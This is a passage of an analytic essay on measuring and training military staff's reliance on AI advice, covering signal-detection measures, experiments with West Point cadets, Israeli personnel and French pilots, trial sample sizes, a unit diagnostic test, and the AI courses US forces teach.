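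A high d′ can also come from knowing the subject rather than from using the AI well. A planner who answers yes-or-no questions without looking at the software's advice, and is right 80% of the time, will match about 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. That may be fine for a commander who only wants good decisions. A trainer who wants to claim that a course taught *reliance* should collect trainees' answers before they see the advice and apply the formula only to cases where those answers differ from it, as Berger and colleagues do. If trainees give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the trainer will need a different measure, such as the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most.

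Every version of the test needs advice with a known right answer. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that a language model's output may be partly right, or that nobody may know whether it is right. A one-page summary might contain thirty true statements but put one bridging unit on the wrong river. Trainers can partly avoid this problem by altering one fact in a summary they have checked. Two experienced officers should agree beforehand that the alteration would change the decision, so that trainees don't lose marks for missing a trivial error.

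A course of action is harder to score, because nobody can be sure how a plan would have turned out. Passi and colleagues describe judging the person's strategy instead of the outcome. If people get a type of question right 60% of the time and the AI almost never fails, an unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly even if the AI turns out to be wrong. This is fairer to the trainee, but it would also reward someone who accepted everything from a good system, so it cannot replace a test that includes known AI errors.

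### When people simply accept more advice

Course A made trainees accept less of everything. Some interventions instead make people accept more advice, good and bad alike, which is harder to notice because accuracy goes up. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave advice based on the photographs and technical details together. The researchers randomly assigned people to see this combined verdict alone, with separate verdicts from the photographs and from the details, with a written explanation, or with both additions. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

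Appropriate reliance, which the researchers define as the share of correct final decisions, rose from 61.8% with the combined verdict alone to 66.9% with the full display. But people had not become better at telling good advice from bad:

| | Combined verdict only | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
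| All advice accepted | 64.9% | 74.1% |

These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the combined verdict and 0.38 for the full display, both very low. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy to expect from people who cannot tell right advice from wrong:

**expected accuracy = (share accepted × AI accuracy) + (share rejected × AI error rate)**

If an AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 5 points, even if people choose at random which advice to accept. Acceptance rose by 9.2 points in the experiment, which alone would account for 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained in accuracy. All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

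On listings where the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference to what people did.

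Military staffs could easily be falsely reassured in the same way. A targeting platform may show that the imagery and signals assessments agree, even though one model produced both. If a course taught analysts to look for agreement on the screen, its graduates might score higher on accuracy but also miss more errors.

The experiment tested displays rather than training, and its participants were ordinary car buyers who never learned how their decisions turned out. It also did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so some of the "accepted" advice only matched what they already believed. There is stronger evidence that the full display made people accept more right advice than that it made them accept more wrong advice, because the differences in how the four groups handled wrong advice could be due to chance. Either way, there was no sign that people detected errors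 better, which could not be seen from the headline figure alone.

### A fair trial

Testing one class before and after a course is easy but shows little about whether the course worked. The trainees might improve because they have seen the test before, because they spent another month with the software, or because the supplier improved the model in the meantime. A fair trial needs a comparison group that takes the same tests and uses the same software, with the same updates, over the same period but doesn't take the course.

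Evaluators should assign people to groups at random, because volunteers for an AI course and officers chosen by their commanders probably differ from their colleagues. A lottery can assign half of the available people to take the course now and half to take it after the trial ends, so nobody misses out. If whole staffs must train together, the lottery has to assign staffs rather than individuals, and the trial needs more people because colleagues influence one another.

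The untrained group should take the same tests at the same times. Ideally, its members spend the same hours practising the underlying job, such as checking plans against engineer reports, but without any lessons on AI. If they carry on with their normal duties instead, a gain in the trained group might come from the extra practice.

Instructors should not tell participants that some outputs are wrong. After a warning, even the untrained will look for errors, and the test will measure how well people search when warned instead of what they notice in routine work. It is better to place the flawed outputs among sound ones in a routine staff exercise and record each acceptance and rejection automatically. Trainees can agree at the start of the year that exercises may contain false material, without learning which exercises do. If the two groups share a headquarters, they should work through the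 cases on the same day, before they can discuss them with each other.

People who have just finished a course on AI errors will expect errors, so a test on the last day overstates the course's effect. The main result should come from a retest weeks or months later, with new cases and at the unit's operational pace. The last-day test is still useful for distinguishing a course that never worked from one whose effect faded.

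Before the first lesson, the trainers should write down what will count as success. For example, they might require that graduates accept wrong advice less often at the retest than the untrained group, and that their acceptance of right advice is no more than five points lower. Otherwise the trainers may be tempted to report only whichever number improved. Mishra and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and then had to report that three of the four hypotheses had failed.

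Simple baselines make the results easier to interpret. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results of people using the AI with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. If trained staff still do worse on average than the software would alone, as all four groups did in the used-car experiment, accuracy does not yet justify the human check. There may still be legal and moral reasons to keep it.

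Changing the procedure may also work better than a course. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. Without any training, this method was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. A targeting cell that mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might therefore do worse with this method. A force with enough people could test this by adding a third group to the trial that uses the method.

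### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that untrained staff accept 60% of wrong advice and the trainers hope that the course will bring this down to 45%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Those two choices supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the observations needed in each group:

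**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170**

An observation here is one person's decision on one wrong recommendation. If every trainee sees only one, each group needs about 170 people.

Few schools can spare that many people, so trainers will want to test each person on several items where the AI is wrong. Six decisions by one person contain less information than six decisions by six people, because someone who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept another. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the number of observations must be multiplied by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.5. Each group then needs 425 observations, or about 71 people with six such items each.

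Adding more wrong items per person soon does little to reduce the number of people needed. With twelve each, the trial would still need about 61 people per group, and no number of items could bring that below 51. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and trainers should check it in a small pilot. Most existing experiments will be a poor guide, since 20 of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis used people without relevant expertise.

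The trial must also be able to detect a course like course A. Suppose each person sees 24 right recommendations along with the six wrong ones, and untrained staff accept 90% of the right ones. With the same correlation, ruling out a ten-point fall in that rate takes about 47 people per group, so 71 is enough. Ruling out a five-point fall takes about 186. Trainers with only 71 people per group should either define success with a wider margin or state that they can't rule out a modest rise in under-reliance.

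None of these figures accounts for differences between the errors themselves. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied widely between listings but hardly between people. Participants rejected wrong advice 15 percentage points more often on one set of eight listings than on another set of eight, but with so few listings the researchers could not rule out chance, despite having 3,840 decisions. If every trainee sees the same six planted errors, the trial mainly shows whether the course helps with those six. It is safer to write thirty or more and give each trainee a random selection.

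Some people will also have been posted elsewhere by the retest. If one in five misses it, each group has to start with about 89 people instead of 71. A school with classes of 25 would then need eight classes to fill both groups.

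## Finding out whether trainees trust AI too much or too little

Before a school fills eight classes for a trial, it has to choose which course to test. That choice depends on which mistakes its people already make. Suppose that two staffs each see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Staff one | Staff two |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
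| Sound decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

A test of accuracy alone would give both staffs the same score. But a course that makes people warier of the AI would help staff one, which misses nearly every error, and would probably harm staff two, which already catches 18 of the 20 errors but also rejects 18 sound recommendations.

A handful of experiments on military personnel now provide some evidence about whether they over-rely on AI, but the results are mixed, so it isn't safe to assume that every trainee does. The Political Declaration's clause on training names only automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often expecting people to rubber-stamp AI targeting recommendations, frequently without any empirical evidence.

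### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the public group had done the same task in 2022. The researchers chose people from the public group who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so that they would resemble the cadets.

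Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they read a line of text giving an adviser's opinion and could then keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the job or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied both descriptions and whether the advice was right.

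The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in the harder ones could not see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
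| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

At face value, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but rejected correct advice just as often. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

The two groups had almost the same trust scores although they behaved quite differently, so a unit that used only the questionnaire would have largely missed the difference. The scores also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice.

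### What the rejection rate counts

The rejection rates of 44% and 45% are probably much too high. The researchers say they limited this analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds. The analysis contains 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580 rounds, and the analysis contains 1,592.

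The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Under this rule, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, read that the AI agreed, and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

Most of the cadets' 229 recorded rejections of correct advice were probably cases of agreement. About half of the advice was correct, which makes roughly 258 rounds for the cadets, so they would have rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. But there were only two possible answers, so a cadet could reject correct advice only after first getting the aircraft wrong. People who scored 77% in practice are unlikely to have been wrong that often, even against the clock. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but it also seems to have counted agreement as rejection.

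The finding on wrong advice is better supported. A separate analysis of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores, estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The size of the gap is uncertain because cadets made only 20 errors, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

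There is a better way to look for algorithm aversion in this experiment, which is to compare AI advice with the same advice from a human. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The figures for the public were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither group seems to have marked advice down because a machine gave it. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% and 23%, so the comparison is safer than the percentages themselves.)

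Cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the text described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the description did not help cadets judge its advice. The researchers still take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But a supplier could easily mislead staff with the same habit by describing its system as well tested.

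### Did training make the difference?

The West Point paper says the academy's instruction in warfighting, decision-making and AI probably helps, but that the study cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is more certain than the paper. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective", but that what cadets receive is probably not typical of the military.

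The study did not randomly assign people to West Point or test the cadets before they arrived. The academy selects its students, and they have chosen a military career. Men made up 72% of the cadet sample and 43% of the public sample. The course director invited 529 cadets to take the survey for a few bonus points. Fewer than half completed it, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

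The two surveys were also three years apart, during which chatbots that make confident mistakes became part of everyday life. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft's tail doesn't require knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is true, but it doesn't address whether people's willingness to believe an AI changed. On the second, they acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the spread of AI tools since 2022. Surveying a civilian group in 2025 would have shown whether the three-year gap affected the results.

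A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. With two possible answers, the public's 52% in practice is hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, and it would be odd to call that a bias. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has good reason to ignore the AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of skill's effect.

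The same analysis gives little support to the idea that AI education explains the gap. If it did, people with a stronger background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but the researchers found no such relationship. General military training or the cadets' habit of defending a decision once they have made it might still explain the gap. To find out, West Point could give a course to a randomly chosen half of a year group and test everybody afterwards.

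### Experiments that found a preference for humans

Israeli researchers tested a much larger military sample and reported the opposite problem. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team built a close replica of an AI system used in targeting and asked participants to judge proposed strikes. They wanted to know whether people would defer more to target intelligence from an AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025).

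According to Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

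This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because a difference in approvals does not show which group was closer to the right answer. If participants approved too many strikes on human officers' advice, their greater caution towards the AI may have been an improvement. It is also unclear whether extra detail would help people reject bad strikes. In the used-car experiment, people who saw more information accepted more right advice but apparently also more wrong advice.

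Some reports from the war in Gaza described very different behaviour. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the Israeli paper cites reports of operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders accepted explains how Lavender was used. Either way, a simulated decision doesn't have the consequences of a real one, and people may be more careful when they know researchers are studying their judgment.

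A French experiment also found that military pilots preferred information from a human to information from an AI when the two were equally reliable. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) put 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots through a simulated ground-attack mission in which they had to choose between the two sources. The pilots knew in advance how reliable each source was supposed to be (20%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Both groups showed the preference, and it was stronger among the operational pilots.

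The researchers tested whether older and more experienced people rely more on automation, as some earlier work suggested, and found that they relied less on it. But the operational pilots differed from the students in both age and experience, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

A pilot makes a mistake by choosing a human who is right 70% of the time over an AI that is right 90% of the time, but not by choosing a human over an equally reliable AI. A trainer who borrows this design should pay most attention to the pairs with unequal reliability, because they show how much accuracy people will give up to hear from a person.

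### A little knowledge of AI

The public group in the West Point study came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and France. They scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

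People with the least background were slightly inclined to reject AI advice. Those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people with the strongest background. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, beginners distrust an unfamiliar machine, while people with some experience are impressed by it but haven't seen enough to recognise its failures.

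If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short introductory course could do harm by turning a sergeant who ignores the software into one who believes it. That possibility is a reason to test people again after a course. The survey does not show that individuals change this way, because it compared different people at one time, and those with more background in AI probably differ in other ways, such as education.

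There is also little evidence for the top of the curve. Kahn and colleagues later reported that the factual questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,000 people answered them correctly, so a high score depended mostly on what people said about their familiarity and experience. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 got both questions right. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets behave better because they start further along the curve, but they found no link between AI background and following wrong advice. They tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curved one.

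### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Sample | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets and public | Answers before and after advice | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often |
| Israeli personnel | Strikes based on AI or human intelligence | More approvals for human intelligence |
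| French pilots | Choice between a human and an AI adviser | Preference for the human at equal reliability |
| Public in nine countries | Answers before and after advice, by AI background | Slight aversion, then over-reliance, then levelling off |
| Australian cadets | Shooting decisions with and without AI labels | No detectable effect |

At West Point, "automation bias" meant abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the Israeli and French experiments, the alternative to the AI was another person's advice. Somebody can prefer human advice and still accept far too much wrong advice from an AI. Suppose that an officer reviews 100 targets from analysts and 100 from an AI, and that 60 in each set are sound:

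| | From analysts | From the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound targets approved (of 60) | 57 | 50 |
| Flawed targets approved (of 40) | 28 | 22 |
| All targets approved (of 100) | 85 | 72 |

This officer approves fewer of the AI's targets than of an analyst's, which matches the Israeli pattern. But the officer also approves more than half of the AI's flawed targets, which is over-reliance. If a trainer saw only the bottom row and taught the officer to treat the AI like an analyst, the officer would approve six more flawed targets.

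Reliance also depends on what people can see for themselves. The Australian cadets could watch the scene on video, unlike an analyst reading an AI summary. They had also learned beforehand that the AI labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest this warning may have led some to ignore the labels altogether.

The stakes may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In the Israeli experiments, aversion grew with expected collateral damage. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 40 people from an air base turned to the automated adviser more often as the risk rose. In another they cite, with 126 students, risk made no significant difference. They suspect that age and work experience explain the difference between the two results, since the air-base group averaged 36 years old and the students 19. However, the operational pilots in their own study leaned away from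 the AI.

None of these samples closely resembles a headquarters staff that has used the same language model every day for a year, so a unit that wants to know whether its own people trust AI too much or too little will have to test them.

### A half-day diagnostic

About 20 people and an afternoon are enough for a rough answer. The test combines the before-and-after answers of the West Point study with its comparison of AI and human advice:

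1. Take 40 yes-or-no questions from the unit's past work, such as whether a bridge could carry fuel trucks. Two experienced officers should agree on each answer.
2. Write one line of advice for each question. Make it right for 28 questions and wrong for 12, in random order.
3. Present half of the advice as the AI's and half as a colleague's. Swap these labels for half of the group, so that each piece of advice appears under both.
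4. Have each person answer with the source reports open, read the advice, and answer again, at the pace the unit keeps on operations. Give no warning about errors and no results until the end.
5. Count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Record how often people switched to wrong advice and how often they refused right advice, separately for each label.

Splitting the advice into 28 right and 12 wrong pieces gives both kinds of error a fair chance to appear. If people's first answers are right 70% of the time, each person will disagree with about eight of the wrong pieces and about eight of the right ones. Half of those will carry the AI label, so 20 people will produce about 84 chances for each kind of error with AI advice. If each person's decisions have the 0.3 correlation assumed for the trial, each error rate will be accurate to within about 15 percentage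 points. That is enough to distinguish a staff that follows 60% of wrong AI advice and refuses 20% of right AI advice from a staff with the opposite pattern, but far too little to grade individuals.

The labels involve a small deception, so the instructor should explain it afterwards. The advice will also be wrong more often than advice from good software, so sharp trainees may grow suspicious during the afternoon. The instructor can check this by comparing their answers to the first 20 questions with their answers to the last 20.

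This test cannot detect errors of omission, and neither could the West Point experiment, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Adding three or four AI summaries, each with an important fact removed, would test for these errors.

The results suggest where to start:

| Pattern | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| People switch to wrong advice from either source | Too little checking | Verification drills |
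| People switch to wrong advice mainly from the AI | Automation bias | Exercises with planted AI errors |
| People refuse right advice from either source | Too much confidence in their own answers | Feedback on their own accuracy |
| People refuse right advice mainly from the AI | Algorithm aversion | The system's track record on the unit's own tasks |
| People often make both errors with AI advice | Poor discrimination | Lessons on where this model fails |

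Before choosing the training, the trainer should split the results by seniority and, if the questions vary enough, by how much harm a mistake would cause. The French results suggest that experienced staff may be more reluctant to use the AI, which an average could hide. If the majors reject correct advice while the lieutenants accept wrong advice, the unit as a whole may look well balanced, and a single lecture on the dangers of AI would lead the majors to reject even more correct advice.

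## The AI courses that armed forces teach

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires all active and reserve Marines to finish the same online course of about 45 minutes by December 31, 2026. Later recruits must take it within 12 months of their entry-level training. A diagnostic would instead let a unit match its lessons to the mistakes its people make.

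The course introduces AI concepts and uses, including how AI can support decisions, and aims for awareness rather than technical skill. Marines practise on GenAI.mil, or on a commercial language model if they use their own devices. A spokesman told Task & Purpose that the course also includes interviews with Marine experts about policy and operations. The order says graduates should have "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and should work faster as a result.

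That aim suits a Marine who ignores good software, but not one who already forwards its summaries without reading them. The course is also too short for much practice, since the targeting exercise described earlier would take two hours, with 40 recommendations at three minutes each. Intermediate and advanced courses should follow in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

### Training for GenAI.mil users

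When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had not yet released formal training or full guides, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. In its launch announcement, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) promised all employees free training "designed to build confidence in using AI". Both accounts could be right if the sessions had not started or the sources did not consider them formal training.

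The department later offered live and on-demand training for each tool on the platform, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told everyone in the department to start using AI immediately and treat it as a daily "teammate".

A supplier does some of the teaching. Google Cloud says that Google runs regular training sessions and office hours with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Google's staff probably know its models better than a unit instructor does. But Google benefits when people use its models more, so a force should not leave it to the company to teach how the models fail.

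Officials often describe training as a way to increase the use of AI. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that further adoption of GenAI.mil would depend less on technology than on training, leadership and showing people how the tools help with daily work. That may well be true, but training can increase use without making people better at telling correct AI output from incorrect output.

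### What Congress requires

Congress has required the Pentagon to offer AI courses, but the main provisions don't require it to find out whether the courses work. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 222*, part of the annual defence law, gave the Pentagon's AI chief 180 days to create distance-learning courses for service members on the foundations of AI and its responsible and ethical design, purchase and use. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 232* opened Digital On-Demand, an online library of lessons on AI and data, to everyone in the department.

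Both sections require the Pentagon to report to Congress on its progress. The reports on Digital On-Demand are due every year through 2029 and must describe how the Pentagon is expanding and promoting the programme. The Pentagon could meet these requirements by counting courses and users.

A similar bill from 2024, the *Next Generation Military Education Act*, listed skills to teach, including recognising the signs of AI-generated content and knowing how people use such content to deceive consumers. The enacted section has no such list. Those two skills would help an officer more against outside deception than with their own planning tool, since the officer already knows that an AI wrote the plan.

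In the following year's law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* gives the department until December 18, 2026, to add the cybersecurity problems that AI creates to its mandatory cyber training. This could touch on reliance, for example because an attacker can hide instructions in a document that make a language model summarise it wrongly. But most of the errors a staff meets will probably be ordinary mistakes, not the result of an attack.

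The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes the proposed 2027 rules on AI that influences the use of force. The summary lists testing, oversight and human involvement, but not training.

A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act* (2026), comes closer to what trainers need. It would require research, which could but would not have to include controlled experiments with and without AI. The research could also measure how confident operators are, how accurately they decide under simulated combat conditions, and how well they keep their skills over time, though the bill would not require this either. These studies would also need to include cases where the AI gives wrong advice.

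### Longer courses

The US Army Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, offered a 48-hour elective called AI Basics in 2026. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 130 students took it, and that nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. The students learned how developers build and train language models, and what tokens are (the pieces of text that a model processes). Each student then built an AI agent for a real problem. A Zambian officer, for example, made one to help soldiers understand doctrine.

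The instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. The comparison is a good argument for teaching how models work, but an error in a polished summary is not as obvious as a jammed rifle.

Building an agent might teach students more about how agents fail than a lecture would. The Zambian officer, for example, could ask the agent 50 doctrine questions and check its answers against the manuals. But people may judge their own work too generously. Hauck does not describe how students tested their agents. Instructors could easily have them swap agents and look for errors in each other's.

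The U.S. Marine Corps and the Naval Postgraduate School have also had students work on real problems. The Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Joint MCU-NPS AI Learning Initiatives Hackathon* invited Marines, civilians, companies and academics to a four-day event in September 2026. Selected participants supplied problems and data for the event.

In the National Guard, the states organise their own training. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) describes two courses by Kelly Ihme, an assistant professor at the Army War College and an intelligence officer in the Pennsylvania Air Guard. One, AI 101, explains what AI is and isn't and discusses trust, ethics and responsibility before covering prompts (the instructions people type) and everyday tasks.

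AI 201 is about when to use AI. Smith (2026), in *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, describes a two-day version that War College faculty taught in Pennsylvania in February. It covers seven skills, including deciding which parts of a task to give to the AI. For example, a planner might let the software format a movement table but work out the bridge loads by hand. The planner makes this decision about reliance before seeing any advice, and still has to judge whatever the software produces.

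Michigan held a three-day course in January with instructors from Navy and Air Force research organisations. Commanders, their staffs and leaders from other state agencies spent the first two days on how AI could support leadership. The third day was a practical workshop for junior officers and experienced sergeants.

### What the courses teach

All of these courses are American, although officers from other countries also attend the staff college. Other armed forces may teach and test differently. The published descriptions mention these topics:

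| Topic | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| How models work | AI Basics in depth; AI 101 and the Marine course in outline |
| Prompting and everyday use | All of the courses |
| Law and ethics | Ethics in AI 101 and the Marine course |
| Known failures | AI 101, mostly as general advice to verify |
| Practice in rejecting bad output | None |

The descriptions give total hours but rarely the time spent on each topic. Michigan's split is the clearest, with two days for leaders and one for hands-on work. If the Marine course divided its time equally among the five topics, each would get nine minutes.

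Ihme tells students to "trust but verify" and describes AI as very good "predictive math" rather than something that thinks or reasons. This description could help a beginner see why fluent text may be false. But it could also lead a planner to reject a sound answer to a hard problem because they assume that software that only predicts words could not have solved it.

General failure rates can mislead in the same way. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, cite research in which language models hallucinated (made things up) more than 70% of the time on some tasks. An officer who applied that figure to a summarising tool that is right 80% of the time would reject a lot of correct output. A course needs failure rates for the model its students will use and the task they will use it for.

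### What the courses measure

The order for the Marine course says only that a Marine's training record will show completion. The course may include a quiz, but the order does not mention one. An online guide for Marines, the Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, says "Tracking is for compliance, not credit" and advises Marines to keep their certificate and a screenshot of the record.

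| Course | Length | Result in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Basic AI Course | 45 minutes | Completion |
| AI 101 | Not stated | Students' comments |
| AI 201 | Two days | Students' comments |
| Michigan leaders' course | Three days | The organiser's comments |
| AI Basics | 48 hours | A working agent |

None of these accounts describes a test of whether students reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. Instructors may run such tests without publishing them, but the published results don't show whether any of these courses improved reliance.

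Students' comments can still show a change in behaviour. Before taking AI 101, Captain Andrew Ward of the Pennsylvania Guard used AI mainly to look up answers. Ward now uses it to summarise personnel files before promotions and assignments, and told National Guard Magazine that 20 files take about five minutes instead of three hours.

Ward also says that users must double-check what AI gives them. The magazine does not report how long checking takes or how many errors users find. Rereading every file would use up all the time saved, so Ward must leave some of the material unchecked. A trainer could test whether users catch errors by removing a qualification from two of the 20 summaries and seeing whether anyone notices before the promotion board meets.

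Time savings don't prove that training was good either. After a Guard course on AI and data, Staff Sergeant Herbert Hailey of Oklahoma built a tool that works out which soldiers have served long enough for an award. The state expects it to save more than 20,400 hours each award cycle. The magazine reports the hours but not the tool's accuracy, which would be easy to test because clerks can calculate years of service by hand for a sample of records.

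A training page for Marines, published under the name jeranaias, relies on a British government trial in which 20,000 civil servants used AI tools for three months. More than 80% did not want to give the tools up, and workers said they saved about 25 minutes a day. The page attributes these results to the training rather than the tools. But if everyone received both, as the page implies, the trial cannot separate their effects. The figures cited on the page also cover only satisfaction and estimated time savings, not errors.

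The staff college is well placed to do better. Its instructors expect the number of students leaving with AI skills to nearly triple next year, which would mean almost 390 if they are counting from this year's 130. A lottery could assign half of them to take the course in the first term and half in the second, with both groups tested in between. Each group would have about 190 people, slightly more than the 186 needed to rule out a five-point fall in how often students accept correct advice. The test would take perhaps two hours of a 48-hour course. The Marine Corps could also phase in its intermediate course by lottery.

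### One short course or longer training for each job

Short courses can reach a whole service quickly. The Marine Corps, for example, set its deadline less than eight months after its order. A common course also gives people shared terms, so a sergeant who warns that a summary contains a "hallucination" does not have to explain the word to the operations officer. Everyone with access to GenAI.mil also needs to know a few rules, such as what they must not upload.

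The National Guard has no common AI course. Its officials define AI literacy broadly, as understanding the basic concepts and using the tools effectively in one's own role, and they have left the teaching to the states. Members from different states could therefore arrive at the same headquarters with very different AI training or none at all.

Training time is also scarce. *Update to Marine Corps Common Military Training Requirements* reduced the U.S. Marine Corps' non-core mandatory training from every year to every two years. The Army's mandatory cyber course has 1.4 million users, according to the U.S. Army's *Army modernizes training for digital future*. A two-hour exercise for all of them would take 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work. Limiting it to 5,000 people who review targets or plans would take 10,000 hours.

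Those 5,000 people also need examples from their own work. DefenseScoop reported that the Army is training the officers who write its doctrine to use approved AI tools immediately. One of their tasks is to find historical episodes to illustrate a manual, so they need to practise checking whether a battle happened as the AI describes it. A targeting analyst needs to practise finding recent evidence about a building. A general course has no room for both, and its instructors may not know either job well enough to write convincing examples of AI errors.

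The Army also has a new career path for specialist officers in AI and machine learning. These officers could help write exercises. But the planners and analysts who receive the AI's advice will mostly have other specialities, so they still need their own training.

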